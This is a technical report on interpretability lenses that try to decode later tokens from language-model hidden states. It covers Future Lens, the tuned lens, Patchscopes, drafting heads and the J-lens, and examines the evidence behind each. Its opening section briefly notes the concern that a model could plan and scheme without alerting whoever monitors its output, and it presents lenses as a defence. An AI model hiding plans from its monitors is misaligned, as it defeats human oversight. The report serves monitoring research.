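# Lenses that read later tokens and attention outputs in language models

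## What a lens reads and what counts as reading ahead

In research on language models, a lens is a map that turns a vector from inside a model into words, or into a score for every word the model could produce. A model's intermediate results are long lists of numbers that people cannot read directly, and a lens expresses them in the vocabulary of the model's output. Older lenses show which word a model is about to produce and at what depth in the model that prediction forms. Newer ones use the vector at one word to try to recover the words that come two, three or more places later.

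Part of the interest in these lenses comes from AI safety. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model that can plan without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting whoever monitors its output. A lens that showed later words before the model wrote them would help guard against this. But the model may not have planned the words a lens recovers, and telling whether it did requires some background on the vectors the lens reads.

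### The vectors inside a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token, one at a time. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each input token into a vector and pass it through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens.

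What happens on the way up is addition. Each layer computes something from the hidden state it receives and adds the result back in:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is that layer's contribution. The sequence of hidden states across layers is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that the stream at any point is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added, and that it does no processing of its own. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

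Attention heads and feed-forward layers (also called MLPs) both add vectors to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at the word "in" computes a value vector from the hidden state at each position up to and including "in", forms a weighted sum of those vectors, and multiplies the sum by its own output matrix. The result is the head output, the vector that the head adds to the stream at "in". Heads in the same layer run in parallel and add their outputs independently, so a researcher can study a single head's output in isolation. Feed-forward layers process each position separately.

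Attention heads in these models attend only to the current token and earlier ones. The hidden state at "in" therefore depends only on "in" and the tokens before it, so any information it contains about a later token is a prediction.

After a normalization step rescales the last-layer hidden state, the unembedding, a fixed matrix $W_U$, turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. Nothing else in the model uses the last-layer state. Heads at later positions take their input from lower layers, which matters for what a model does with a forecast.

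### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies those final steps too early. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the model and treats it as if it had already reached the top:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

This amounts to setting the contributions of all the remaining layers to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. It works surprisingly well on GPT-2, where the decoded probabilities approach the model's final prediction more or less steadily from layer to layer, but it does not work well on several other models. For BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, Belrose and colleagues found that the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often just the input token. They also measured a systematic bias toward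 some vocabulary items in GPT-Neo-2.7B, of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

Their diagnosis is that layers do not all represent the same thing in the same way, so a matrix fitted to the last layer misreads the earlier ones. The tuned lens therefore translates first:

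$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Belrose and colleagues train an affine map for each layer, consisting of the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$, while leaving the model unchanged. They train each map to match the model's own final probability distribution at that position, not to predict the word that came next in the text. Training therefore does not reward the map for learning facts about language that the model lacks, which is a concern with every trained decoder.

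Both lenses target the next token, because the unembedding scores candidates for the position immediately after the one it reads, and the tuned lens is trained toward those same scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes them the same way. If "York" appears in a logit-lens reading at "in", it is scored as a candidate for the next token, where it would be wrong. It may have leaked from a forecast of the token after next, but the reading can't show that.

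In this report, reading ahead means reading toward later positions in the text, but the literature also uses "ahead" for later layers at one position. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a complaint that uses the second sense, that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead". On a prompt that calls for an unstated intermediate step, it decodes the final answer at layers where the intermediate concept should appear. The critics' own proposal, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, does reach later positions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They build it from the average effect of a hidden state on the final-layer states at its own position and all later ones.

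### Counting offsets

Pal and colleagues use the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J-6B continues with "New", then "York", then "City". For the hidden state at "in", the last token of the prompt, "New" is at offset 0, "York" at offset 1 and "City" at offset 2. The logit lens and the tuned lens are already meant to read the token at offset 0, so reading ahead begins at offset 1.

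The numbering of later tokens varies between papers and sometimes within one. Pal and colleagues number the tokens as above in their methods, but their abstract counts from the position of the hidden state, so offset 1 becomes position $t+2$. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) numbers the next three tokens 1, 2 and 3, which are offsets 0, 1 and 2. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui report on prediction 8 tokens ahead, which is offset 7.

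Offsets are counted in tokens rather than words, so some examples of reading ahead are less impressive than they sound. A long or rare word often spans several tokens, so recovering the token at offset 1 may only mean finishing a word that began at offset 0.

Most of these studies use the model's own continuation as the target, rather than the text a human author wrote next. They generate it greedily, always choosing the top-ranked token, because if a model samples tokens at random from its probabilities, the token at offset 3 depends partly on draws that haven't happened yet, and no hidden state could contain it with certainty.

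### Three claims that need different evidence

Suppose a trained lens receives the hidden state at "in" and returns "York" for offset 1. People have drawn three conclusions from results of this kind, often without separating them:

1. The later token can be recovered from the hidden state.
2. The model uses that information when it generates text.
3. The model computed that information because later positions would need it.

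Successfully decoding a later token supports only the claim that the token is recoverable, and even that claim needs controls. "York" follows "New" so often that a decoder that could read only "New" could still answer "York" correctly. Even a very simple model can learn such pairs. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers, just a token vector and an unembedding, can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Hanna and Ameisen give a more extreme example, a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A decoder could predict its tokens far into the future, but this would not be evidence that the model was thinking ahead.

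So a decoding result is meaningful only when compared with what the decoder would have achieved anyway. Ma and Rui trained linear decoders on three models' continuations of ordinary text and compared them with a baseline that knew only how common each token is. By offset 7 the decoders did no better than the baseline at any layer, though they were trained on 1,000 text samples and more data might have improved them slightly. On rhyming couplets, where the rhyme word was at a similar distance, decoders reading the end of the first line did far better. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) uses a different control. It compares positions where a model must choose between "a" and "an", which depends on the word after the article, with randomly chosen positions in matched text. In late layers, the decoder's top five guesses included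 the word after the article up to about 90% of the time, much more often than they included the following word at the random positions. Both groups contained only cases where the model had predicted the two tokens correctly, so the gap is not simply due to the model making more mistakes at the random positions.

Pal and colleagues caution that when one method fails to decode a later token, the information may still be in the state in a less prominent form, so they also trained more powerful decoders. However, such decoders are also better at computing the token themselves rather than reading it from the state.

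Testing whether the model uses the information requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change the hidden state and check whether the later text changes accordingly. Ma and Rui did this with their couplets, replacing the hidden state at the line break with one from a run with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line often switched to the new rhyme. In every other model they tested, the swap had almost no effect, although in the largest of them a decoder could read the coming rhyme from the same position. One explanation they offer is that attention heads had carried information about the rhyme word to the line break, but nothing later used it. A similar mismatch occurs with lenses that target the next token. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) ranked types of component in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model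 by how much toxic language a lens found in them, and again by how far toxicity fell when they altered each one. The two rankings were negatively correlated, at −0.43.

A forecast of "York" at the position of "in" can affect the later text in two ways. It can change the next token, which then becomes part of the input, or attention heads at later positions can read it from the hidden state. Those heads cannot read the last-layer state, so a forecast that appears only there can affect the later text only through the next token.

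Researchers set their own criteria for when a model's use of a later token counts as planning. Hanna and Ameisen require that an internal representation of the later token cause the model to produce both that token and a context in which it fits. A model that writes "an" because it represents "accountant" meets this standard. In their counterexample, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" by the time it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" later, but it would have written "is" either way. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) has a similar requirement, that suppressing the representation change the next token and at least one other token on the way to the target. By either standard, much of the causal use of later tokens is not planning.

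The claim about purpose concerns training, and no reading from a finished model can settle it. During ordinary training, an error at a later position adjusts the computation at earlier positions too, because attention connects them. A model could therefore learn to compute something at "in" that is useless for predicting "New" and helps only with later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this pre-caching. Alternatively, the features that best predict "New" might happen to be good for predicting "York" as well, which they call breadcrumbs. In either case, a lens would return "York" and an intervention might succeed. Researchers can distinguish the two by training one model normally and another so that later errors cannot adjust earlier computation, then measuring how much worse the second one predicts.

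A smaller comparison in *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* gives a reason to take the breadcrumbs possibility seriously. It compares a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to predict the next token from its shallow layers. The fine-tuning targeted only offset 0, but it also made tokens at offsets 1 and 2 easier to decode from the intermediate hidden states, with a smaller advantage at the larger offset. This result is only suggestive, because such fine-tuning ordinarily lets errors at later positions shape the states at earlier ones.

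Pettyjohn and colleagues classify published lenses by the vector they read and the map they apply to it. For someone starting out, the target and the claim at stake matter just as much:

| Vector to read | Target to predict | Kind of decoder | Claim at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Next token (offset 0) | Logit lens, or tuned lens with one trained map per layer | None about later tokens |
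| Hidden state | A token at a chosen offset of 1 or more | Trained linear map, or a soft prompt (a few trained input vectors fed to the frozen model) | Recoverable |
| Hidden state, mainly in middle layers | Present and later tokens together, with no single offset | J-lens, computed from the model's gradients | Recoverable; use needs a separate intervention |
| Output of one attention head | Usually the next token | Trained map from head output to vocabulary | Recoverable from what that head adds |
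| Hidden state | A whole phrase | Trained decoder that generates text | Recoverable |
| Hidden state copied in from another run | The text the model then generates | None beyond the model itself | Used |
| None; compare two whole models | Next-token error under each training objective | None | Computed for later use |

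## Training a lens to predict later tokens

A direct way to build a future-token lens is to collect many hidden states, record the tokens the model went on to produce, and train a decoder to predict those tokens from the states. Pal and colleagues developed this approach in *Future Lens*, and later studies have reused it on other models. *Future Lens* compares four decoders. Two are linear maps that read only the hidden state. The other two copy the hidden state into a fresh run of GPT-J-6B on unrelated text and use the model's own upper layers to decode it. One of the copying decoders did best by a wide margin, but unlike the linear maps, it also received part of the continuation as input.

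### The sample and the scores

Pal and colleagues took their text from the Pile, the 825-gigabyte collection used to train GPT-J. They sampled 100,000 token positions for training and another 1,000 for testing, with more than 500 tokens of preceding text on average. The linear maps used all 100,000 training positions, and the trained copying decoder used 10,000 of them.

They kept only positions where GPT-J's top choice for the next token matched the text. This simplified the analysis, but it also favours the decoders, because text where the model gets the next token right is more predictable than average and probably stays predictable for another token or two. The accuracies below therefore apply to these positions, not to text in general.

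The target at each offset was the token that GPT-J ranked first there. Precision@k is the share of test positions where the decoder's top token was among GPT-J's top $k$ at that offset, so precision@1 requires an exact match. Surprisal, which measures how bad the misses are, is $-\log p$, where $p is the probability that GPT-J gave to the decoder's top token. A decoder that returned "Jersey" instead of "York" would fail on precision@1, but its surprisal would be low if GPT-J had also given "Jersey" a high probability.

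### Four decoders for one hidden state

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and let $N$ be the offset. The simplest decoder, the vocabulary map, goes straight from the state to a score for each of the 50,400 tokens:

$$\hat{y}_N = \text{softmax}(G_{\ell,N}\,h_{\ell,t})$$

The state map extends the tuned lens. It predicts the last-layer state that GPT-J will have $N$ positions later, and then applies the model's own unembedding:

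$$F_{\ell,N}\,h_{\ell,t} \approx h_{28,\,t+N}, \qquad \hat{y}_N = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(F_{\ell,N}\,h_{\ell,t})\big)$$

In the Madison Square Garden example, the state map for offset 1 takes the state at "in" and estimates the last-layer state at "New", the state from which GPT-J predicts "York". Pal and colleagues trained a separate map of each type for each of the 28 layers and each offset from 0 to 3.

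The remaining two decoders transplant the state $h_{\ell,t}$ into a run of the model on a different prompt. Pal and colleagues run GPT-J on a generic prompt $c_1,\dots,c_m$, such as "The multi-tokens present here are" followed by an opening quotation mark. At layer $\ell$ they overwrite the state at the prompt's last token with $h_{\ell,t}$ and let the model continue. If the model produces "New York City", which nothing in the prompt suggests, the information must have come from the transplanted state.

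For offset 0 the prompt and the state are enough. For later offsets the new run needs some token at each position in between, and the equations in *Future Lens* fill those positions with the tokens from the original run:

$$\hat{y}_N = \text{Model}\big(c_1,\dots,c_m,\;x_{t+1},\dots,x_{t+N}\;\big|\;h_{\ell,m}\leftarrow h_{\ell,t}\big)$$

These are the given tokens. When the decoder has to predict "York", its input already contains "New".

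Pal and colleagues first tried four fixed prompts of this kind, with no training. They then replaced the words with a soft prompt, a sequence of ten trained vectors. For each layer, they kept GPT-J frozen and trained the ten vectors to minimize the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the transplanted run's prediction and the original model's prediction at the same offset. Prompts trained for offset 1 worked best and also did well at the other offsets, while prompts trained for offset 2 or 3 did poorly at offset 1. The main results therefore use a single soft prompt per layer.

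The decoders differ greatly in size. Ignoring bias terms, a vocabulary map has $4{,}096 \times 50{,}400$, or about 206 million, trained weights. A state map has $4{,}096^2$, or about 16.8 million. A soft prompt has $10 \times 4{,}096 = 40{,}960$, about 1/400 as many as a state map and 1/5,000 as many as a vocabulary map. The full set of 112 vocabulary maps has about 23 billion weights, nearly four times as many as GPT-J itself.

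A state transplanted at layer 14 still passes through the upper half of a 6-billion-parameter model, which has already learned to turn such states into text. The soft prompt only has to steer those layers, so it isn't necessarily the weakest decoder. The number of trained weights limits how much a decoder could have memorized from its training examples, but not how much computation it can apply to the state.

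### Results on GPT-J

The table gives precision@1 in percent at the best layer for each decoder. The conference version of *Future Lens* has four columns of results but only three offset labels. The unlabelled column must be offset 0, since its values are far too high for any later token.

| Decoder | Trained weights per map or prompt | Given tokens | Offset 0 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 | Offset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
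| Vocabulary map | 206 million | No | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| State map | 16.8 million | No | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Fixed prompt | 0 | Yes | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Soft prompt | 40,960 | Yes | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

For comparison, Pal and colleagues used 900,000 Pile documents to build a bigram baseline, a table of the token that most often follows each token. It was right 20.1% of the time at offset 1. They did not report a baseline for offsets 2 and 3.

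With 1,000 test positions, the 95% margin of error on 48.4% is about ±3 percentage points. The soft prompt's lead at offset 1 is far larger than that, but the fixed prompt is indistinguishable from the bigram table at that offset, and the difference between the two linear maps is too small to interpret. Each value is the best of 28 layers, which biases it slightly upward.

The soft prompt was most accurate at layer 14 for later tokens, whereas accuracy for the next token peaked at the last layer. Pal and colleagues took this to mean that the middle layers encode information about subsequent tokens. But the method itself favours middle layers over later ones, because attention heads at later positions can read a transplanted state only in the layers above where it was inserted. A state inserted at layer 26 has very few layers left in which to affect the token after next. GPT-J's upper layers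 could therefore contain the same information even if this decoder can't detect it there.

Pal and colleagues also split the layer-14 results at offset 1 by the type of token at which they read the state. The soft prompt was right much more often after ordinary lower-case words (51.9%, against 26.4% and 20.8% for the linear maps) than after lower-case fragments from the middle or end of a word (32.5%). These two groups have about 420 and 120 positions, but some others are much smaller. Only 24 test positions end in a number, so the soft prompt's 33.3% there is 8 correct answers, with a 95% interval from about 18% to 53%. For upper-case tokens with a leading space, the soft prompt got 6 of 19 right, against 5 for the linear maps. Pal and colleagues write that the soft prompt beat the linear model for every type of token, but in their table it did worse for upper-case tokens without a leading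 space, at 23.3% against 29.2% and 26.3%. These small groups have too few positions for either the soft prompt's leads or this exception to mean much.

The model's confidence affected accuracy more than the type of token did. At offset 1, the soft prompt was right 26% of the time when GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30%. This rose to 57% for probabilities of 30–60%, 77% for 60–90%, and 95% above that. Pal and colleagues suggest that users can generally trust the lens when the model is confident. That is reasonable, but the higher accuracy doesn't show that confident states contain more information about later tokens, because GPT-J is likely to be confident in boilerplate, fixed expressions and repeated text, where the later token is easy to guess from the tokens around it.

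The lens did not work mainly on names such as "New York City", which a model could store as a unit. Its accuracy on names spanning several tokens was 44%, 42% and 37% at offsets 1, 2 and 3, similar to the overall results or a little lower. Pal and colleagues conclude that information about later tokens is widespread. They don't say how many names the test set contained, so the lower value at offset 3 may be noise.

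### What the given tokens contribute

If a decoder receives only the state at "in" and returns "York" at offset 1, the answer must have come from the state. When the decoder also receives "New", it may have taken the answer from that token, because "York" often follows "New". A correct answer is then evidence about the state only to the extent that the decoder would have done worse without the state.

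Several results suggest that the given tokens matter. Without them, accuracy falls with distance, as one would expect of a forecast. The state map, for example, drops from 29.2% at offset 1 to 15.8% at offset 3. The fixed prompt, which receives the given tokens, improves from 20.8% to 36.5% over the same range. A token at offset 3 can't be easier to foresee than one at offset 1, so the likely explanation is that three given tokens help more than one. The soft prompt's lead over the fixed prompt also shrinks, from 27.6 points at offset 1 to 10.4 at offset 3. Pal and colleagues report an average lead of 24.8% over the best baseline method. This is close to the soft prompt's margin over the linear maps, but not to its margin over the fixed prompt, which saw the same given tokens.

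The surprisal results also support this. At offset 1, the fixed prompt was right less often than the state map, but its average surprisal was much lower (8.8 against 14.1). GPT-J assigned higher probabilities to the fixed prompt's wrong answers than to the state map's. A decoder that is given "New" will usually return something that can follow "New", even without any information about the original text.

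The best-known picture from the paper may show the effect too. Pal and colleagues used the soft prompt to build a visualization that prints four decoded tokens for each layer and position. Their example text is "Marty McFly from", in which GPT-J's tokenization leaves the "y" of "Marty" as a separate token. They note that at this token the model assumes Marty's surname to be "Donough". The printed cells include "GreenbergDonough" at layers 12 and 13 and "WalshDonough" at layer 16. "Donough" is a strange continuation of "Greenberg" but a natural one for "Mc", the actual next token. The simplest explanation is that the tool supplied "Mc" before decoding the second token, regardless of what it had decoded as the first. If so, the middle-layer states at "y" only needed to contain something that made "Donough" a good guess after "Mc", not the surname "McDonough" itself.

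Pal and colleagues describe the same example in stronger terms on the paper's project page, *Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State* (2023), where they write that by the time GPT-J reads "from", it "already knows that it wants to say" *Back to the Future*. The lens does return that title at layer 25, but the state may not have contained all of it, because the lens may have supplied part of the title itself.

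Pal and colleagues' only control for this was the bigram baseline, and its value depends on which token it received, which they don't report. A bigram table normally predicts from the token immediately before, which at offset 1 is the given token "New". If they used it that way, the comparison is good, because a table built from 900,000 documents comes close to the best possible prediction from one preceding token. Most of the gap between 20.1% and 48.4% would then have to come from the state. The comparison would still be imperfect, since the table came from ordinary text while the test used GPT-J's own predictions at favourable positions. But if the table received "in" and had to skip over "New", the comparison can't show how much the given token contributed. At offsets 2 and 3, where the decoder had two or three given tokens, there is no comparable baseline.

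A more direct check is to run the trained soft prompt with a state from unrelated text and measure how much accuracy remains. Pal and colleagues did not do this, but their experiment includes something close to it. Later positions never read the state at layer 28, so a transplant there cannot affect any token beyond the next one. A soft prompt trained for layer 28 and scored at offset 1 therefore predicts from the given token alone. Pal and colleagues plot accuracy for that layer along with the others but do not discuss it as a control.

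Even if the state contributes a lot to the soft prompt's success, the state at "in" might not contain a forecast of "York". It might contain only the information that the text is about a sports arena in an American city, which GPT-J's upper layers could combine with the given "New" to predict "York". This objection applies much less to the linear maps, which are given no tokens and can do little computation of their own. Their 29.2% at offset 1 is less impressive, but it is cleaner evidence that a single state contains information about the token after next.

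### Linear maps on other models

Pal and colleagues tested only GPT-J, a model from 2021. Later studies have mostly repeated the linear part of their method, without given tokens.

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* fits a version of the state map to newer models, using 80,000 to 90,000 training examples per model. It restricts the map to a rotation, which can turn the hidden state but not stretch it, and trains the map to match the model's probabilities at the later position. Its test at randomly chosen control positions is a closer replication of *Future Lens* than its test on cases with "a" and "an". In Llama-3.3-70B, the decoder's top five tokens at offset 1 included the right one for 45.1% of the random positions, compared with 81.8% of positions where an article was due. The figures were 57.0% and 94.8% for a French model choosing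 between forms of "the", and 36.9% and 91.4% for an Italian model choosing between forms of "a".

These numbers are not comparable with the 29.2% for GPT-J, because a top-five score is more lenient than precision@1 and the study's filter for correct predictions also covered the token at offset 1. Still, a linear map can recover some information about that token in models of up to 70 billion parameters and in several languages. The map works best in the late layers (the last one for Llama-3.3-70B), not the middle. This supports the suspicion that the soft prompt peaks at layer 14 more because of how transplants work than because of where the information is.

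The probes that Ma and Rui trained on Pile continuations have the same form as the vocabulary map. Their accuracy declined steadily with distance in all three models tested, from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. The probes were scored on about 21,000 tokens, so the decline is not due to sampling error. The linear maps on GPT-J declined in the same way, which makes the rise with the fixed prompt look even more like an effect of the given tokens. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also uses linear look-ahead maps, on Gemma 2, to study why information about later tokens arises in training.

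### Transplants into other prompts

A transplant does not have to go into the same layer of the same model, and the new prompt does not have to ask for the original continuation. In 2024 Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues built a general framework, Patchscopes, around these choices. A Patchscope takes a hidden state from layer $\ell$ and position $i$ of one run, optionally transforms it with a function $f$, and inserts the result at layer $\ell^*$ and position $i^*$ of another run:

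$$h^*_{\ell^*,\,i^*} \leftarrow f(h_{\ell,i})$$

The second run can use a different prompt and even a different model. *Future Lens* keeps the model and layer the same, sets $f$ to the identity, and uses either a generic or a trained prompt. The logit lens is also a special case, in which the transplant goes from layer $\ell$ directly into the last layer. The tuned lens does the same with an affine map for $f$.

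The prompt determines what the reading is about. A prompt of repeated pairs, such as "cat → cat; hello → hello;", leads the model to name whatever the inserted state represents. A prompt containing a few names with short descriptions leads it to describe an entity instead. In both cases the model can generate its answer freely, without being given any tokens from the original text.

That removes one source of the answer but makes another more prominent, namely what the model recalls while running the second prompt. Suppose a researcher inserts the state at the end of "Madison Square Garden" into a description prompt, and the model writes that it is an arena in New York City. The state may have contained the location, or it may have contained only the identity of the arena, and the model recalled the location during the second run. The description can also be true without predicting what the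 original run would have written next. To use a Patchscope as a future-token lens, a researcher still has to compare its output with the original continuation, one offset at a time.

### Prediction heads built for speed

The largest effort to predict later tokens from hidden states was meant to speed up text generation, not to interpret models. A language model normally needs one full pass for every token it writes. Engineers attach extra output modules, called prediction heads (unrelated to attention heads), that draft several tokens at once. The model then checks the whole draft in a single pass and keeps the part it would have written anyway. This technique is called speculative decoding.

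*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) gives the usual form. The main body of the model produces its normal final state at position $t$, and head $k$ produces an additional state $h_t^{(k)}$. All the heads share the model's output matrix:

$$p_t^{(k)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,h_t^{(k)}\big)$$

This is a prediction for token $x_{t+k+1}$, so head $k$ predicts offset $k$. If the rest of the model is frozen, the head is effectively a future-token lens. It differs from the state map mainly in using a small neural network instead of a single matrix.

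Freezing the model matters because a lens is meant to show what the model contains without being trained to predict further ahead. Many systems train the heads and the model jointly, so errors on later tokens change the model's hidden states. Finding later tokens in those states is then weak evidence about the original model. *L-MTP* (2025) first freezes the model and trains small feed-forward heads on text that the model generated, which is close to the set-up in *Future Lens*. It then trains the heads and the model together, so only readings taken before this second stage describe the original model.

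The engineering papers are of limited use as measurements because they focus on speed. Medusa (Cai et al., 2024) adds heads to an already trained model and trains them either alone or jointly with the model. It can make generation up to 3.6 times faster. *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* (Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch, 2025) points out that the results cover only speed and leave out the accuracy of the heads. Engineers also have no reason to check whether a head finds the later token in the state or works it out by itself, since the draft is equally useful either way.

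Mehra and colleagues measured the accuracy. They used four Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and had them translate German sentences into English. Each head was a copy of the model's final transformer layer, fed from the layer below and trained on 200,000 sentence pairs. They compared the heads with what the model implies about offset 1 when it cannot see the next token, which one can calculate by considering every possible next token $v$:

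$$p(x_{t+2}\mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{v} p(x_{t+2}\mid x_{\le t},\,v)\;p(v\mid x_{\le t})$$

For the prompt about Madison Square Garden, this means running the model with "New" added, with "Manhattan" added, and with each other plausible next token, then averaging the predictions, weighted by each token's probability. Mehra and colleagues call this marginalization. To keep the number of runs manageable, they considered only the most likely next tokens, which together made up 99% of the probability.

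The table shows how often the correct token at offset 1 was among the top five, in percent.

| Pythia model | Head on frozen model | Best joint training | Marginalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 50.0 | 59.0 | 68.2 |
| 1B | 59.0 | 62.3 | 73.0 |
| 1.4B | 57.3 | 64.2 | 76.0 |
| 2.8B | 60.7 | 66.7 | 77.7 |

Heads on the frozen models fell 14 to 19 points short of marginalization. Joint training closed part of this gap, but the settings that did best at offset 1 also lowered next-token accuracy by 1 to 3 points compared with the frozen models, which is direct evidence that joint training changes the model being read. The test covered the last 20 tokens of each of 50 sentences, the same nominal size as the *Future Lens* test. Tokens from one sentence are not independent, so small differences between columns are uncertain, but the columns rank in the same order for all four models.

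Mehra and colleagues attribute the shortfall to early specialization. They applied the unembedding to intermediate layers, as the logit lens does, and found that large models approach their final next-token prediction well before the last layer. They argue that by then the network has probably discarded information needed to predict later tokens. They also tried joint training with heads that read a weighted mixture of all the layers. This gave the best offset-1 score for the three smaller models but still fell well short of marginalization.

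Another reading is that the state contained less information about later tokens to discard. Marginalization doesn't require the state at "in" to contain anything about "York", because it runs the model again with each of many candidate next tokens. A model whose states held no information beyond the next token would still score well if it usually gave one candidate a high probability and was good at continuing from it. Mehra and colleagues attribute the better scores of larger models to more concentrated next-token probabilities, which leave fewer candidates to consider. On this reading, the gap between marginalization and a frozen head is roughly the part of the later prediction that the model has not made yet. However, the comparison somewhat favors marginalization, because Mehra and colleagues fine-tuned the models on translation before computing the marginalization scores.

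Prediction at offset 1 is also easy in translation, because the German sentence largely determines the English one. Marginalization was much less accurate on open-ended text. A drafting head's high accuracy in one domain is therefore weak evidence of what hidden states contain in another.

Instead of using separate heads, recent methods often append placeholder tokens, called mask tokens, to the text and have the model predict at those positions as well. A mask token after "in" occupies the place where "New" will go, and the model uses that position to predict "York". *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) observes that ordinary language models contain a lot of information about tokens beyond the next one, and fine-tunes models with mask tokens to bring it out. It uses speculative decoding to measure how much of that information is usable, since a drafted token saves time only if the model accepts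 it. The fine-tuning preserves next-token performance but also trains the model to predict further ahead, so the accuracy afterwards doesn't solely reflect information the model already had.

*Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) avoids that problem by using mask tokens without any training. It also analyses when this should work. Let $h_m$ be the last-layer state at the mask token and $h_v$ the last-layer state that the true next token would have had in the same place. The more closely $h_m$ and $h_v$ point in the same direction, the more likely the correct token at offset 1 is to appear among the mask token's top $K$ predictions. This is almost true by construction, because the unembedding gives similar scores to similar states. The layers must therefore turn a placeholder into something resembling the state at "New" without receiving "New"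 as input.

Methods based on mask tokens test something broader than a lens does, because a mask token can attend to every position in the prompt, including "Madison" and "Square", and passes through all the model's layers. The heads that Mehra and colleagues trained can also use the whole prompt, though to a lesser degree, since each contains a full attention layer. Success with these methods shows that the model can work out a later token from the whole prompt in one pass, even if no single hidden state contains it. The decoders in *Future Lens* and the small feed-forward heads in *L-MTP* read one state at a time. Of these, only the ones that are given no tokens and use a frozen model show what that state contains about later words.

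## Deriving a lens from the model's own gradients

The decoders described so far learned from examples that paired hidden states with the tokens that followed. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic instead compute the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from the model's own gradients. The J-lens never receives a target token, so it can't learn from its training data that "York" follows "New". But unlike a future-token lens, it can't be set to a particular offset, so its readings mix words one place ahead with words twenty places ahead.

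### Building the J-lens

Take the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and change one of its numbers slightly. The layers above pass the change upward at position $t$, and attention heads pass it on to later positions. The last-layer states at $t$ and at every later position $t'$ then shift a little. For very small changes the shift is proportional to the change, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian gives the proportions:

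$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in number $i$ of the later state per unit change in number $j$ of the earlier state. Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, also computes these derivatives.

A Jacobian from a single text partly reflects what that text happens to do with the state. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the general tendency, so they averaged over all source positions $t$, all present and later target positions $t'$, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, drawn from something like the model's training data:

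$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The result is one square matrix per layer. To read a state, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's normal final steps:

$$\text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Fitting the lens takes the most computation, with one backward pass per text for every number in the hidden state, or 4,096 passes per text for a model as wide as GPT-J. After that, each reading takes one extra matrix multiplication.

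Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ corresponds to one token, and Gurnee and colleagues call these rows J-lens vectors. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, because averaging is linear, a token's vector is also the direction in which a small change to the state raises that token's score fastest on average across contexts. This makes the vectors useful for intervening on the state as well as reading it.

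A toy model with two numbers per state and two tokens, "New" and "York", shows the arithmetic. Its unembedding takes the score for "New" from the first number of a last-layer state and the score for "York" from the second. In the middle layers the order is reversed, so the state at "in", $h = (1, 3)$, represents "New" strongly and "York" weakly. Suppose the Jacobians for the present position and the next one are the same in every text:

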